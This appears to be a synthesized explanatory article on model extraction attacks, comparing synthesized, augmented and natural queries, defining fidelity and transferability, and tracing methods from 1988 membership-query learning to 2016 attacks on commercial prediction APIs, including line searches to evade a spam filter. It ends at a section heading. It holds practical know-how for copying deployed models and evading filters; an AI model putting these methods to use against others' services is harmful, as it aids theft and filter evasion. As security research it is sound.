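# Synthesized, augmented and natural queries in model extraction attacks

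## What a query is, where queries come from and how a copy is scored

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack that copies a machine-learning model through its public interface. Companies often keep a trained model on their own servers and charge customers to send it inputs, such as photographs or questions, and receive its outputs. An attacker who collects enough of these outputs can train a second model that behaves much like the first. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the attack on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They noted that an attacker may want to avoid paying for each prediction, learn something about private training data, or study a spam filter to get past it.

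Whatever the motive, the attacker needs inputs to send. Researchers have tried generating them from scratch, altering a few real examples, and taking existing images or text from public collections. They have compared these options since around 1990, before anyone described copying a model as theft, and are still doing so with language models in 2026.

### The extraction loop

The model under attack is the victim, and the copy is the substitute (some papers write surrogate, student or knockoff). A query is any input that the attacker sends to the victim. The attacker picks a batch of inputs, sends them, records each output beside its input, and trains the substitute on these pairs as though the victim's outputs were the correct answers. The attack can end there, but often the attacker uses the half-trained substitute to choose the next batch and repeats the process. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues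 (2018), in *PRADA*, described this loop as a general algorithm for image classifiers, in which every round adds newly labelled inputs to all the earlier ones and retrains the substitute. The same scheme fits chatbots. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, describe the extraction of a large language model as training on a set of pairs $(q_i, r_i)$, where $q_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is the response, and $i$ runs from 1 to $B$.

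The query budget $B$ is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send. It depends on price, rate limits and the risk of discovery. Tramèr and colleagues reported that in 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for access to a customer's model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's problem as finding the set of at most $B$ inputs that yields the most information about the victim. Nobody can compute in advance how much information a set of inputs will yield about a large network, so attackers rely on rules of thumb, and the main ones are the query sources described below.

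A query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack can use, and the attack may reach its best result well before using them all. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) make this point in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, after auditing 47 papers on image classifiers. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends plotting the quality of the copy against the number of queries, which shows when more queries stop improving the copy.

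How much an attacker learns from each query also depends on the form of the output. A hard label is only the predicted class, such as "8". Many services also return probabilities, for example 0.81 for "8", 0.12 for "3" and small values for the other digits, from which the attacker learns that this 8 looks somewhat like a 3. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference on a classifier of small colour photographs. With 10,000 queries, their substitute matched the victim on 64% of test images when trained on hard labels and 77% when trained on probabilities.

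### Three sources of queries

A synthesized query is an input that the attacker computes from scratch. The simplest examples are a grid of random pixel values for an image classifier and a string of random dictionary words for a classifier of film reviews. More elaborate versions use a search procedure or a trained generator. The attacker needs to know only the input format, such as the image size, and needs no example inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues found the usual name for such attacks, "data-free", ambiguous. They applied it to every attack that trains the substitute without real data, even if the generator had been trained on real images.

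An augmented query begins with a seed example, a real input that suits the victim's task. The attacker might take a handwritten 3 and make each pixel slightly lighter or darker, so that the classifier becomes less sure it is a 3. In text, the attacker can start from a seed question such as "What causes asthma?" and expand it with a template ("Explain to a student what causes asthma") or a follow-up ("Which of these causes is most common in children?"). Liu and colleagues include an attack of this kind, QEDKS, in their comparison. Seeds can be easy to collect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, ten for each class. Collecting seeds would be much harder for medical scans. Papernot and colleagues and Juuti and colleagues both call altered images "synthetic", even though the images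 began as real ones.

Natural queries are real images or texts that the attacker sends unchanged. They may have nothing to do with the victim's task. For example, an attacker might send a photograph of a dog to a digit classifier, or a sentence from Wikipedia to a classifier of film reviews. Pal and colleagues did both, drawing their images from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and their sentences from a public set of Wikipedia articles. The attacker needs only a public collection like these and has to know only what type of input the victim takes. Natural queries can also be close to the task, as when an attacker has photographs of pedestrian crossings from a different continent, and such data is more useful.

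These requirements describe only the queries, but data can also enter an attack through the substitute. Attackers of image classifiers commonly start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers often fail to report this. Even if such an attacker sends only random noise as queries, part of the copy's ability still comes from ImageNet's photographs. The effect is hard to avoid with language models. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of attacks, the substitute was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was a working assistant before the first query, so its final score partly reflects what it could already do.

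### Constructing inputs and choosing from a pool

The three sources reflect an older distinction between constructing inputs and choosing them from a pool. It comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner decides which examples to have labelled. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) argues that extraction is active learning with the victim as the labeller. A learner who constructs inputs can ask about any point, which learning theory calls a membership query. Suppose a victim labels numbers between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high" and switches at some unknown point. The learner can locate the switch to within a thousandth in ten queries by always asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval. A learner who chooses from a pool can ask only about numbers the pool contains, so the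 gaps between them limit the precision. However, the pool's members are real inputs, whereas the midpoint between two photographs is usually a double exposure that no camera would take. Choosing from the pool also uses no queries. In Pal and colleagues' attack, the current substitute labels the whole pool on the attacker's own machine, and the attacker sends the victim only the items that look most useful, for instance those on which the substitute is least certain.

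### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. If a handwritten 3 is blended into an 8 in a hundred small steps, the classifier's output changes at some step, and the blend at that step lies on the boundary between the two classes. Two classifiers with the same labelled regions return the same hard label for every input, so for an attacker who sees only hard labels, copying the victim amounts to copying its boundaries. Attackers are interested in inputs near these boundaries because the label for an ambiguous figure shows which side it falls on, whereas the label for a clear 3 mostly confirms what a half-trained substitute already predicts. The attacker cannot see the victim's boundaries, however, and has to use the substitute's as a guide, which can be badly wrong in the early rounds.

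An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that a person wouldn't notice but that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Papernot and colleagues show two apparently identical pictures of a stop sign, one of which a network classifies as a yield sign. The standard methods for making such a picture use the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a change in each pixel. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, which an attacker has for the substitute but not for the victim. Adversarial examples that fool the substitute often fool the victim as well, and some attackers build the copy solely for this purpose. Attackers can also use the same calculation to make augmented queries, because it moves a seed example toward a boundary.

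### Four scores

Write $v(x)$ for the label that the victim gives to an input $x$, and $s(x)$ for the substitute's label. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Take $N$ real test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Two scores follow:

$$\text{Task accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)]$$

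Task accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which it gives the same label as the victim, including the victim's mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that the two goals conflict whenever the victim is imperfect. If the victim is right on 90% of the test inputs, a substitute that labels all of them correctly has a fidelity of only 90%. A thief who wants a useful product would prefer that substitute, while someone preparing a further attack on the victim would prefer one that also reproduces the victim's errors.

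The third score leaves real data behind. Draw $M$ inputs $u_j$ uniformly at random from the whole input space, so that for an image each pixel takes any permitted value with equal probability:

$$\text{Uniform agreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[s(u_j)=v(u_j)]$$

Tramèr and colleagues reported the complement of this quantity, the uniform error, alongside the error on test data. The reason for measuring uniform error, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain, is that a learner who constructs queries is not tied to any natural distribution of inputs, so error on that distribution is no longer the obvious measure. A uniform sample covers the cases that matter reasonably well for a model with a few numerical inputs, but not for one that takes images. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey can take $256^{784}$ forms, roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros, and practically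 all of them look like static.

For transferability, the attacker alters $K$ real inputs $x_k$ into adversarial examples $x'_k$ that change the substitute's label, and counts how many change the victim's label as well:

$$\text{Transferability} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[v(x'_k)\neq v(x_k)]$$

A more accurate copy does not always get a higher score of this kind. Papernot and colleagues trained one copy of a traffic-sign classifier from 500 seed images and others from 1,000. The first classified 60% of test signs correctly and the others 71%, but the first copy's adversarial examples fooled the victim about as often or more often. Comparisons between papers are unreliable because larger changes to an image fool more classifiers, and there is no standard size. Among twelve papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, the maximum change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

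### A worked example

Suppose a digit classifier labels real digits perfectly and labels every image of static "8". One attacker sends it 10,000 images of static, gets "8" each time, and trains a substitute that labels everything "8". A second attacker sends real digits and trains a substitute that matches the classifier on 95% of them but happens to label all static "1".

On uniformly random images, the first copy, trained on synthesized queries, always agrees with the victim and the second never does, so their uniform agreement scores are 100% and 0%. On a balanced test set of 1,000 digits, the victim labels 100 as "8". The first copy matches the victim only on those 100, so its fidelity is 10%, no better than guessing, while the second copy's is 95%. The first copy has no decision boundary, so no alteration to an image changes its label and transferability cannot be computed.

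Real classifiers come close to this. When Pal and colleagues sent uniform noise to their victims, the label "6" dominated the outputs of the digit classifier and "frog" those of the photograph classifier, while many other labels hardly appeared. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) trained a substitute on a digit classifier's outputs for 60,000 images of uniform noise, and it reached only 11.72% accuracy on real digits. Other computed images worked much better. A substitute trained on random black-and-white pixels reached 76.58%, and one trained on patterns from the Ising model, a formula from physics that makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other, reached 98.02%. These substitutes had nearly the same architecture as the victim and learned from its probabilities, both of which make extraction easier.

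Copies made from real data also show a gap between the scores. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted the same classifier of clothing images, using the same labelled queries and changing only the random elements of training. The copies agreed with one another on about 93% of test images and about 60% of uniformly random ones. Low agreement on uniformly random images therefore does not prove that a copy classifies clothing poorly.

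The choice of score also matters for language models. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so Liu and colleagues measured fidelity by text similarity and measured capability separately, as average accuracy on six standard tests. At 1,000 queries, the QEDKS attack, which expands a set of seed questions, had the highest similarity (0.349) and an accuracy of 59.1%. A simple attack that sent prompts from a fixed pool unchanged had a higher accuracy, 61.1%, with a similarity of 0.337. Model Leeching, which wrapped pool prompts in templates, had almost the same accuracy, 61.05%, but a similarity of 0.073. Liu and colleagues attribute this low similarity to the training data, since Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answer and discards the rest of the victim's response, so the queries alone do not explain it.

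## 1988–1994: computed queries that people could not label

Learning theorists worked out what a program gains by constructing its own inputs long before anyone used such inputs to copy a commercial model. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared several kinds of question that a program could ask a teacher. In the simplest, the membership query, the program constructs an input and the teacher says only whether it belongs to the concept. In her poker example, the concept is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A query might set a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the teacher would answer no. In an equivalence query, the program proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample.

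A human expert can hardly be expected to check a complete rule, so Angluin suggested testing it on random labelled examples instead. If the rule is wrong on 1% of inputs, 500 random examples have a more than 99% chance of including at least one that it gets wrong. Unlike a membership query, this test needs a supply of typical inputs.

Theorists valued membership queries because they made some hard learning problems tractable. In the standard model of the time, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner receives random labelled examples and must find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on only a small share of new ones. Many kinds of rule seem impossible to learn efficiently this way. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) lists several that become learnable once the learner can also construct queries, including decision trees and finite automata (simple machines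 that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it).

Constructed queries can also reduce the number of labels needed. Freund, Seung and colleagues compared midpoint queries with random examples for finding a threshold on a line in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. The error after $m$ labels shrinks like $2^{-m}$ with midpoint queries, but only like $1/m$ with random examples.

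Angluin knew that the gains had limits. If the concept contains just one string of $n$ bits, almost every query gets the reply no, and in the worst case the learner needs $2^n-1$ queries, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits. She also foresaw that a program that studies X-rays of possible tumours might identify which features to ask about but be unable to produce a realistic X-ray that has them.

### Finding hidden units by bisection

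Around 1990, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang of the NEC Research Institute developed a working method for training small neural networks with membership queries. Their networks consisted of threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The inputs at which a unit switches form a flat surface called a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. The hyperplanes of a layer of hidden units divide the input space into regions, and an output unit combines the hidden units' results. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had proved that fitting such a network to examples alone is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

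Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, described the task as building a network that computes the same function as an existing "target" network. Apart from the motive, this is model extraction. The method begins with two training examples, $x_+$, which the target labels positive, and $x_-$, which it labels negative. Since the labels differ, at least one hidden unit must switch somewhere on the straight line between them:

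$$x(t) = x_- + t\,(x_+ - x_-), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The learner queries the midpoint, $t=0.5$, and keeps the half whose two ends have different labels. Suppose the switch lies at $t=0.3$. The midpoint comes back positive, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5. The next query, at 0.25, comes back negative and leaves 0.25 to 0.5. Queries at 0.375 and 0.3125 both come back positive, so after four queries the switch must lie between 0.25 and 0.3125, an interval one sixteenth as long as the original. In general, $k$ queries locate the boundary to within

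$$2^{-k}\,\lVert x_+ - x_-\rVert$$

Twenty queries narrow it to about a millionth of the segment's length.

The learner needs $n$ points to determine a hyperplane over $n$ inputs, so it nudges the first point in various small directions and searches for the surface again each time. It then solves the equations $w\cdot p_i = \theta$ for $i = 1,\dots,n$, where the $p_i$ are the boundary points, $w$ holds the unit's weights and $\theta$ is its threshold. Multiplying $w$ and $\theta$ by the same positive number changes nothing, so the learner can usually fix $\theta$ at 1, which leaves $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. At 20 queries per point, a unit with 200 inputs takes roughly 4,000 queries. The learner repeats the search between other pairs of examples to find the remaining units. Standard methods then find the output weights quickly.

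Baum had proved that the method always finds enough units if the target has at most four hidden units. With more, several hyperplanes may pass between the same two examples, and the search can repeatedly find some of them while missing the others. This rarely mattered in practice. On random targets with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang recovered at least 197 units in each of five trials, and the copies classified at least 98% of new inputs correctly. On smaller targets, the query method reached 99% accuracy on new inputs in an hour and a half, while ordinary backpropagation fitted only 90% of its training data after 150 hours.

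Baum and Lang also tried parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Bisection needs values between 0 and 1, which bit strings never contain, so they extended the definition of parity to fractional inputs. They could do this because a program supplied the labels. The extended target had 200 parallel hyperplanes, one for each step in the count of ones. The search found only 46 of them, but the copy was still right on 99.7% of random 200-bit strings, because such strings nearly always contain between 80 and 120 ones and the 46 hyperplanes were those in the middle of the range.

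These queries are hard to classify as either synthesized or augmented. They start from real examples, as augmented queries do, but a point halfway between two examples may not resemble either one.

### The digit experiment of 1992

In 1992 the two researchers applied the idea to handwritten digits, with people supplying the answers. The outcome is in the title of their conference paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, where "oracle" means whatever supplies the labels. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) cite the paper as Baum and Lang in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, but Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) cite it as Lang and Baum in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*.

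According to Bary, who quotes the procedure, Baum and Lang wanted to separate two digits, such as 4 and 7, with a single hyperplane, starting from one image of each. A direct version of the algorithm would have flashed one midpoint after another on a screen and had the subject type a label for each. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes at this, so they had the subject scan through the space of images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability".

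They then measured how well the resulting hyperplane classified other digits and compared it with five alternatives. Three standard methods that learned from additional real digits did better. So did a very crude rule that used no human answers and assigned each new digit to whichever of the two starting images was closer. This rule amounts to using the hyperplane that bisects the line between the two images at right angles. Only a randomly tilted hyperplane through the midpoint of that line did worse than the one based on people's answers.

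This ranking is the measured result, and Bary reports no error rates with it. Baum and Lang's explanation, that finding the boundary was beyond human competence, is an interpretation. Later retellings go further. Angluin and colleagues write that the algorithm typically queried something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people responded very inconsistently. According to Freund and colleagues, many of the images contained no recognizable character. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) uses a fused 3 and 5 as its example and calls the query wasted. But in the procedure Bary quotes, subjects looked for the boundary themselves instead of labeling blurs one at a time. The poor hyperplanes are therefore better evidence that people place a boundary badly than that they cannot label a given image.

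The 1990 method probably made people's labeling errors more damaging because it took its extra boundary points close to the first one. If two boundary points are ten units apart and one is misplaced by two units, the line through them tilts by about 11 degrees. If they are one unit apart, the same mistake tilts it by about 63 degrees. Close spacing is harmless when a program supplies exact labels.

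Many researchers concluded from the experiment that membership queries were of no practical use, and Bary names it as one of the main reasons that people almost never used them. Bary thinks this conclusion was too broad. Scanning for the edge between two digits is an unnatural task, and other questions might have suited people better. The algorithm also worked from two real examples when it could have drawn more.

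### Teachers who may decline or make mistakes

One response was to change the theory to allow for bad answers. If a teacher makes occasional random slips, the learner can repeat the question and take the majority reply. This fails if the teacher always gives the same wrong answer to the same question, which is the case Angluin and colleagues studied. They cited psychological research showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, and defined two new kinds of query. A limited membership query may get the reply "I don't know". A malicious membership query may get a wrong answer. In both cases, they assumed that an adversary chooses which inputs get the bad replies.

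For limited queries, they also relaxed the definition of success. A rule could count as correct however it classified the "I don't know" inputs, since if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the program's answer hardly matters. They found efficient algorithms for several kinds of rule, though most also needed truthful answers to equivalence queries. The running time is allowed to grow with the number and length of the inputs that get bad replies. This is reasonable for a few exceptional strings, but there are far too many blurs between two digits for it to be practical.

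Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, came closer to the digit problem. In their model, the teacher may answer wrongly near the boundary, and the learner's typical examples come from outside that region. They extended Baum's algorithm to learn the intersection of two halfspaces (the inputs on the correct side of both hyperplanes) despite these unreliable answers. Yan and Chaudhuri, in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, later showed that a learner can also learn from a labeller's refusals to answer. Their algorithm needs fewer queries when the labeller is better informed or makes fewer errors.

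### Selecting from real inputs

Another response was to stop constructing inputs. Speech researchers, for example, could record hours of talk cheaply, and the expensive part was paying someone to label it. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed drawing real inputs at random and requesting labels only for those that could still teach the learner something. They called this selective sampling. If $C_S$ is the set of rules that fit the labelled examples $S$, the useful inputs are those in the region of uncertainty:

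$$R(S) = \{x : c(x) \neq c'(x) \text{ for some } c, c' \in C_S\}$$

Asking for an input's label is pointless if every rule that fits the examples gives that input the same label. Nobody can list all the rules that a neural network could represent, so Cohn and colleagues trained two networks on the same examples, pushing one to label as little of the input space positive as possible and the other as much as possible. They then requested labels for inputs on which the two networks disagreed.

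On a threshold problem with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially as the number of labels grew. The curves Cohn and colleagues fitted to their results give an error of about 4% with 150 selected examples, against 13% with 150 random ones. Selection helped less on a more realistic problem, predicting whether an electrical power system was secure. With 2,500 examples, the error was 4.21% when 2,000 of them were selected and 4.82% when all were random.

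They also tested the simpler strategy of querying inputs that a single network classified with low confidence, and it sometimes failed badly. In one case, the positive inputs filled two separate triangles, and the first random sample missed one of them. The network labelled that whole triangle negative with high confidence, so the learner spent ten rounds of queries refining its estimate of the other triangle. An extraction attacker who queries the inputs that the substitute classifies with the least confidence runs the same risk.

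For a large network, or inputs with many dimensions, the region of uncertainty may cover nearly the whole input space until training is almost finished. In that case, selective sampling is no better than choosing at random for most of the training.

Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed a related method, query by committee, in 1992. The learner draws a real input and picks two rules at random from those that fit the labels so far. It asks for the input's label only if the two rules disagree. Freund and colleagues proved that, for certain classes of rule, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of labels if the labels contain no mistakes. The number of unlabelled inputs the learner examines to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, but the number of labels it requests grows only roughly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They noted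 that using real inputs might also avoid the problem of unrecognizable digits.

Their main argument for filtering had nothing to do with human error, however. Suppose the learner must find two thresholds, each between 0 and 1, and future inputs will test each of them half the time. Every midpoint query halves the set of possible answers and so yields one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no reply can give. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the intervals that remain, a learner who guesses at random within them has an expected error of

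$$\frac{L_1+L_2}{6}$$

The error starts at one third. Ten queries divided equally between the thresholds cut each interval to $1/32$ and the error to about 1%. Ten queries on the first threshold alone cut its interval to $1/1024$, but leave the second interval at 1 and the error at about 17%. Both learners receive ten bits and every label is correct, so the difference in error comes from how they divide their queries.

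Filtering real inputs prevents this, because inputs that test the second threshold keep arriving and causing disagreement. A learner that constructs all its queries gets no such information about the inputs it will face later. Bonnie Eisenberg and Ronald Rivest proved a general version of this in 1990. For many natural classes of rule, constructed queries cannot greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs if it does not know where future inputs will come from.

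### Small changes to real examples

In 2012 Pranjal Awasthi, Vitaly Feldman and Varun Kanade proposed letting a learner construct inputs, but only within a fixed distance of a real example. For inputs made of $n$ bits, an $r$-local query differs from some training example in at most $r$ bits. Setting $r=0$ limits the learner to its original examples, and $r=n$ allows any query. In extraction terms, local queries are augmented queries and the training examples are the seeds.

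Bary recounts a proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whatever number of changes a local query may make to a real input, allowing one more helps with some learning problem. Changing a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough to learn certain rules efficiently if the real inputs are spread fairly evenly over the space. But if no rule fits the data perfectly and the inputs are uniformly distributed, anything a learner can do with a constant number of changes it can also do with random examples.

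Bary studied queries that make only one change, the smallest possible step, and proved that even these can make a hard problem tractable. In an experiment, people judged the sentiment of tweets and supplied extra information resembling the answer to a one-change query. The classifier did better with fewer examples, and the questions were easy enough to put to crowd workers. The experiment used a looser form of question than the theory, so it supports the general approach more than the theorem. A tweet usually stays readable after one word is changed, whereas an image halfway between two digits may show nothing recognizable.

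### Labels from experiments and programs

Constructed queries have worked well where no person has to interpret them. In 2004, Ross King and colleagues described in *Nature* a "robot scientist" that investigated the functions of yeast genes. It chose which mutant strain to grow and which nutrients to add, and a laboratory robot ran the experiment. The label was whether the yeast grew, so an unusual mixture of nutrients was as easy to test as a common one. Choosing experiments this way cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

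The power-system problem was similar. Before Cohn and colleagues worked on it, Jenq-Neng Hwang and colleagues had built queries by running a trained network backwards to find inputs on which it was uncertain. Solving a set of equations then showed whether the power system would be secure under those conditions. Cohn and colleagues called the results impressive but warned that the method could miss a whole region, as in the triangle example.

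Even researchers who had human labellers in mind sometimes used a program instead. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) tested methods that compute new pieces of text to be labelled. Each run produced different texts that people would have had to label, so the experiment replaced the human expert with a classifier of nearly state-of-the-art accuracy. Training a model on the classifier's labels is the same procedure as model extraction, though done for a different purpose.

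### A victim that always returns a label

The failure with digits does not carry over directly to extraction, because a victim model assigns a label to every valid input, including a blur between a 5 and a 7. A fixed classifier also normally gives the same image the same label each time. Even if the blur has no true label, the victim's label is correct for the attacker's purposes, because the attacker wants to copy the victim's behaviour. Bisection therefore works as it did on Baum and Lang's target networks, and attackers later used line searches of this kind against deployed classifiers.

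A query is unanswerable if the oracle has no reliable label for it, which is the usual explanation for what went wrong in 1992. A query is uninformative if its label is reliable but the learner learns little from it about the inputs that matter, as with the ninth and tenth queries on a threshold the learner has already found. When a victim model replaces the person as the oracle, queries are no longer unanswerable but can still be uninformative.

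An attacker can waste many queries even when every label is accurate. In the parity experiment, Baum and Lang's copy lacked 154 of the target's 200 hyperplanes but was wrong on only 0.3% of random strings. Finding the other 154 would recover real parts of the target's boundary, but would improve accuracy on random strings by at most 0.3 percentage points. Image classifiers leave far more room for such waste, since most possible images look like static.

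The old remedies are therefore not equally useful to an attacker. A theory of "I don't know" replies is little help if the victim never gives one. Selecting real inputs and making small changes to them are still useful, because both keep the queries near the inputs on which the copy will be judged. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Angluin and colleagues could ignore how their program treated blurs, and so can an attacker who wants high fidelity on real digits. The copy's answers on blurs do matter to an attacker who wants high uniform agreement or the victim's exact weights.

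Attackers also lose a way to spot poor queries when a model replaces a person as the labeler. A person who sees an image of static can say that it isn't a digit, so the researcher learns that the query was a poor one. A classifier that returns only hard labels gives static a label such as "8", and the attacker can't distinguish that label from the one for a real 8.

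## 2005–2016: computing queries from scratch against simple models

Constructed queries became practical again once a program supplied the labels. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced TREPAN, which trains a readable decision tree on the outputs of a hard-to-interpret neural network. Other researchers later compressed large, slow models into small ones in much the same way. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) treats both as active learning with another model as the oracle, and notes that the learner can submit existing data or construct new inputs. Security researchers then applied the idea to other people's models.

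### Lowd and Meek's line search

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who sends test messages to an account and sees which ones the filter blocks. The filter is a linear classifier, which flags a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The spammer needs only the smallest change that gets a message through, not a full copy of the filter, but one way to find that change is to learn the weights. Lowd and Meek gave the spammer one flagged message and one accepted message to start from, and assumed nothing about how typical messages are distributed.

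Suppose the victim has two numerical features and returns "positive" whenever $2x_1 - 0.5x_2 > 1$. The attacker sees only labels, and knows that (2, 1) is positive and (0, 0) is negative. The attacker starts by changing the positive example into the negative one, one feature at a time. Changing $x_1$ from 2 to 0 gives (0, 1), which is negative, so the weight of $x_1$ must be positive. The attacker then bisects between (0, 1) and (2, 1) to find the boundary at $x_1 = 0.75$.

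Next, the attacker moves $x_1$ back from the boundary by exactly 1, to (−0.25, 1). The total now falls short of the threshold by $w_1$, whatever that weight is. A search along the second feature shows that the label changes at $x_2 = -3$, a move of −4. That move made up the whole shortfall, so $-4w_2 = w_1$ and the second weight is −1/4 of the first. With more features, the attacker repeats this last search for each one:

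$$w_i = \frac{w_1}{\Delta_i}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in feature $i$ that brings the input back to the boundary. If even a very large change in either direction does not affect the label, the attacker treats that feature's weight as zero.

Like Baum and Lang's method, this one recovers the weights only up to scale. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which extends label-only recovery to an attention head (a component of modern language models), notes that label-only queries cannot reveal the length of a linear classifier's weight vector, however many are made. An attacker who wants only the labels doesn't need the scale.

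*I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a 2022 survey of model stealing, calls this the earliest model-stealing attack, although Baum and Lang's method was very similar. According to the survey, the attack takes 11 or more queries per weight. Later methods need fewer. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed that an attacker who only wants to evade a linear classifier can use fewer queries because they don't need to recover the weights.

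Line searches need features that can take intermediate values, but a word is either in an email or not. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight changes the label only in a message that is almost at the threshold, and finding such a message can be as hard as finding a set of numbers with a prescribed sum. They therefore did not try to recover the weights in this case and instead designed a search that improves an accepted message step by step. The message it finds never requires more than twice the smallest possible number of changes.

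They tested this search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median successful run against a naive Bayes filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. The median successful run against a maximum-entropy filter, with only 1,000 common words, changed 12 words and took 10,000 queries. More than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. But 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second failed at the start, because swapping words between the two initial messages never revealed one that mattered. These queries are closer to augmented than synthesized, since each one is an edited real email.

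### Solving for the weights of a logistic regression

Tramèr and colleagues needed no example to start from, because the services they studied returned probabilities. Logistic regression, which all of these services offered or were expected to offer, is a linear classifier that converts its total into a probability $p(x)$. The conversion is easy to undo. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p$ divided by $1-p$, give back the total:

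$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w\cdot x + \beta$$

The bias $\beta$ is the threshold with its sign reversed. Every query therefore yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough.

Take the same victim as before, now returning probabilities. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equal to |
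|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | $\beta$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | $\beta + w_1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | $\beta + w_2$ |

The first row gives $\beta = -1$. Subtracting it from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -0.5$, this time with the correct scale. The attacker can now compute the victim's output for any input. For (3, 2), the total is $-1 + 6 - 1 = 4$ and the probability is 0.982. Infinitely many lines would have fitted the three labels alone (negative, positive, negative).

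The choice of inputs hardly matters as long as each one adds a new equation. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would fail because none of them involves the second weight. Tramèr and colleagues used random inputs, which are almost certain to work, and could send them all in one batch because no query depended on an earlier answer. On two-class models trained on a range of public datasets, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the victims on every test input and every uniformly random input, and the probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price, the largest of these attacks would have cost about six cents. This cost does not depend on the size of the training set.

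With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker fits the substitute to the returned probabilities by numerical optimization. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, the substitute agreed with the target on 99.96% of test data after 265 queries and on 100% after 530. Each query gives the attacker more information than in the two-class case because it returns five probabilities.

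Tramèr and colleagues applied the same fitting procedure to small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. These networks are harder to extract because the optimization can settle on a solution that is good but not exact. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 4,450 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.89% of test data and 99.82% of uniform inputs. With half as many queries as unknowns, agreement was 98.17% on test data and 94.32% on uniform inputs.

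"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016) copied a ten-class digit model on Amazon's live service with 650 queries, for seven cents. Copying a second model took an extra step because Amazon by default sorts each numerical feature into bins before using it. The attack used line searches to find the edges of the bins, and in total it took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

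### Finding the paths through a decision tree

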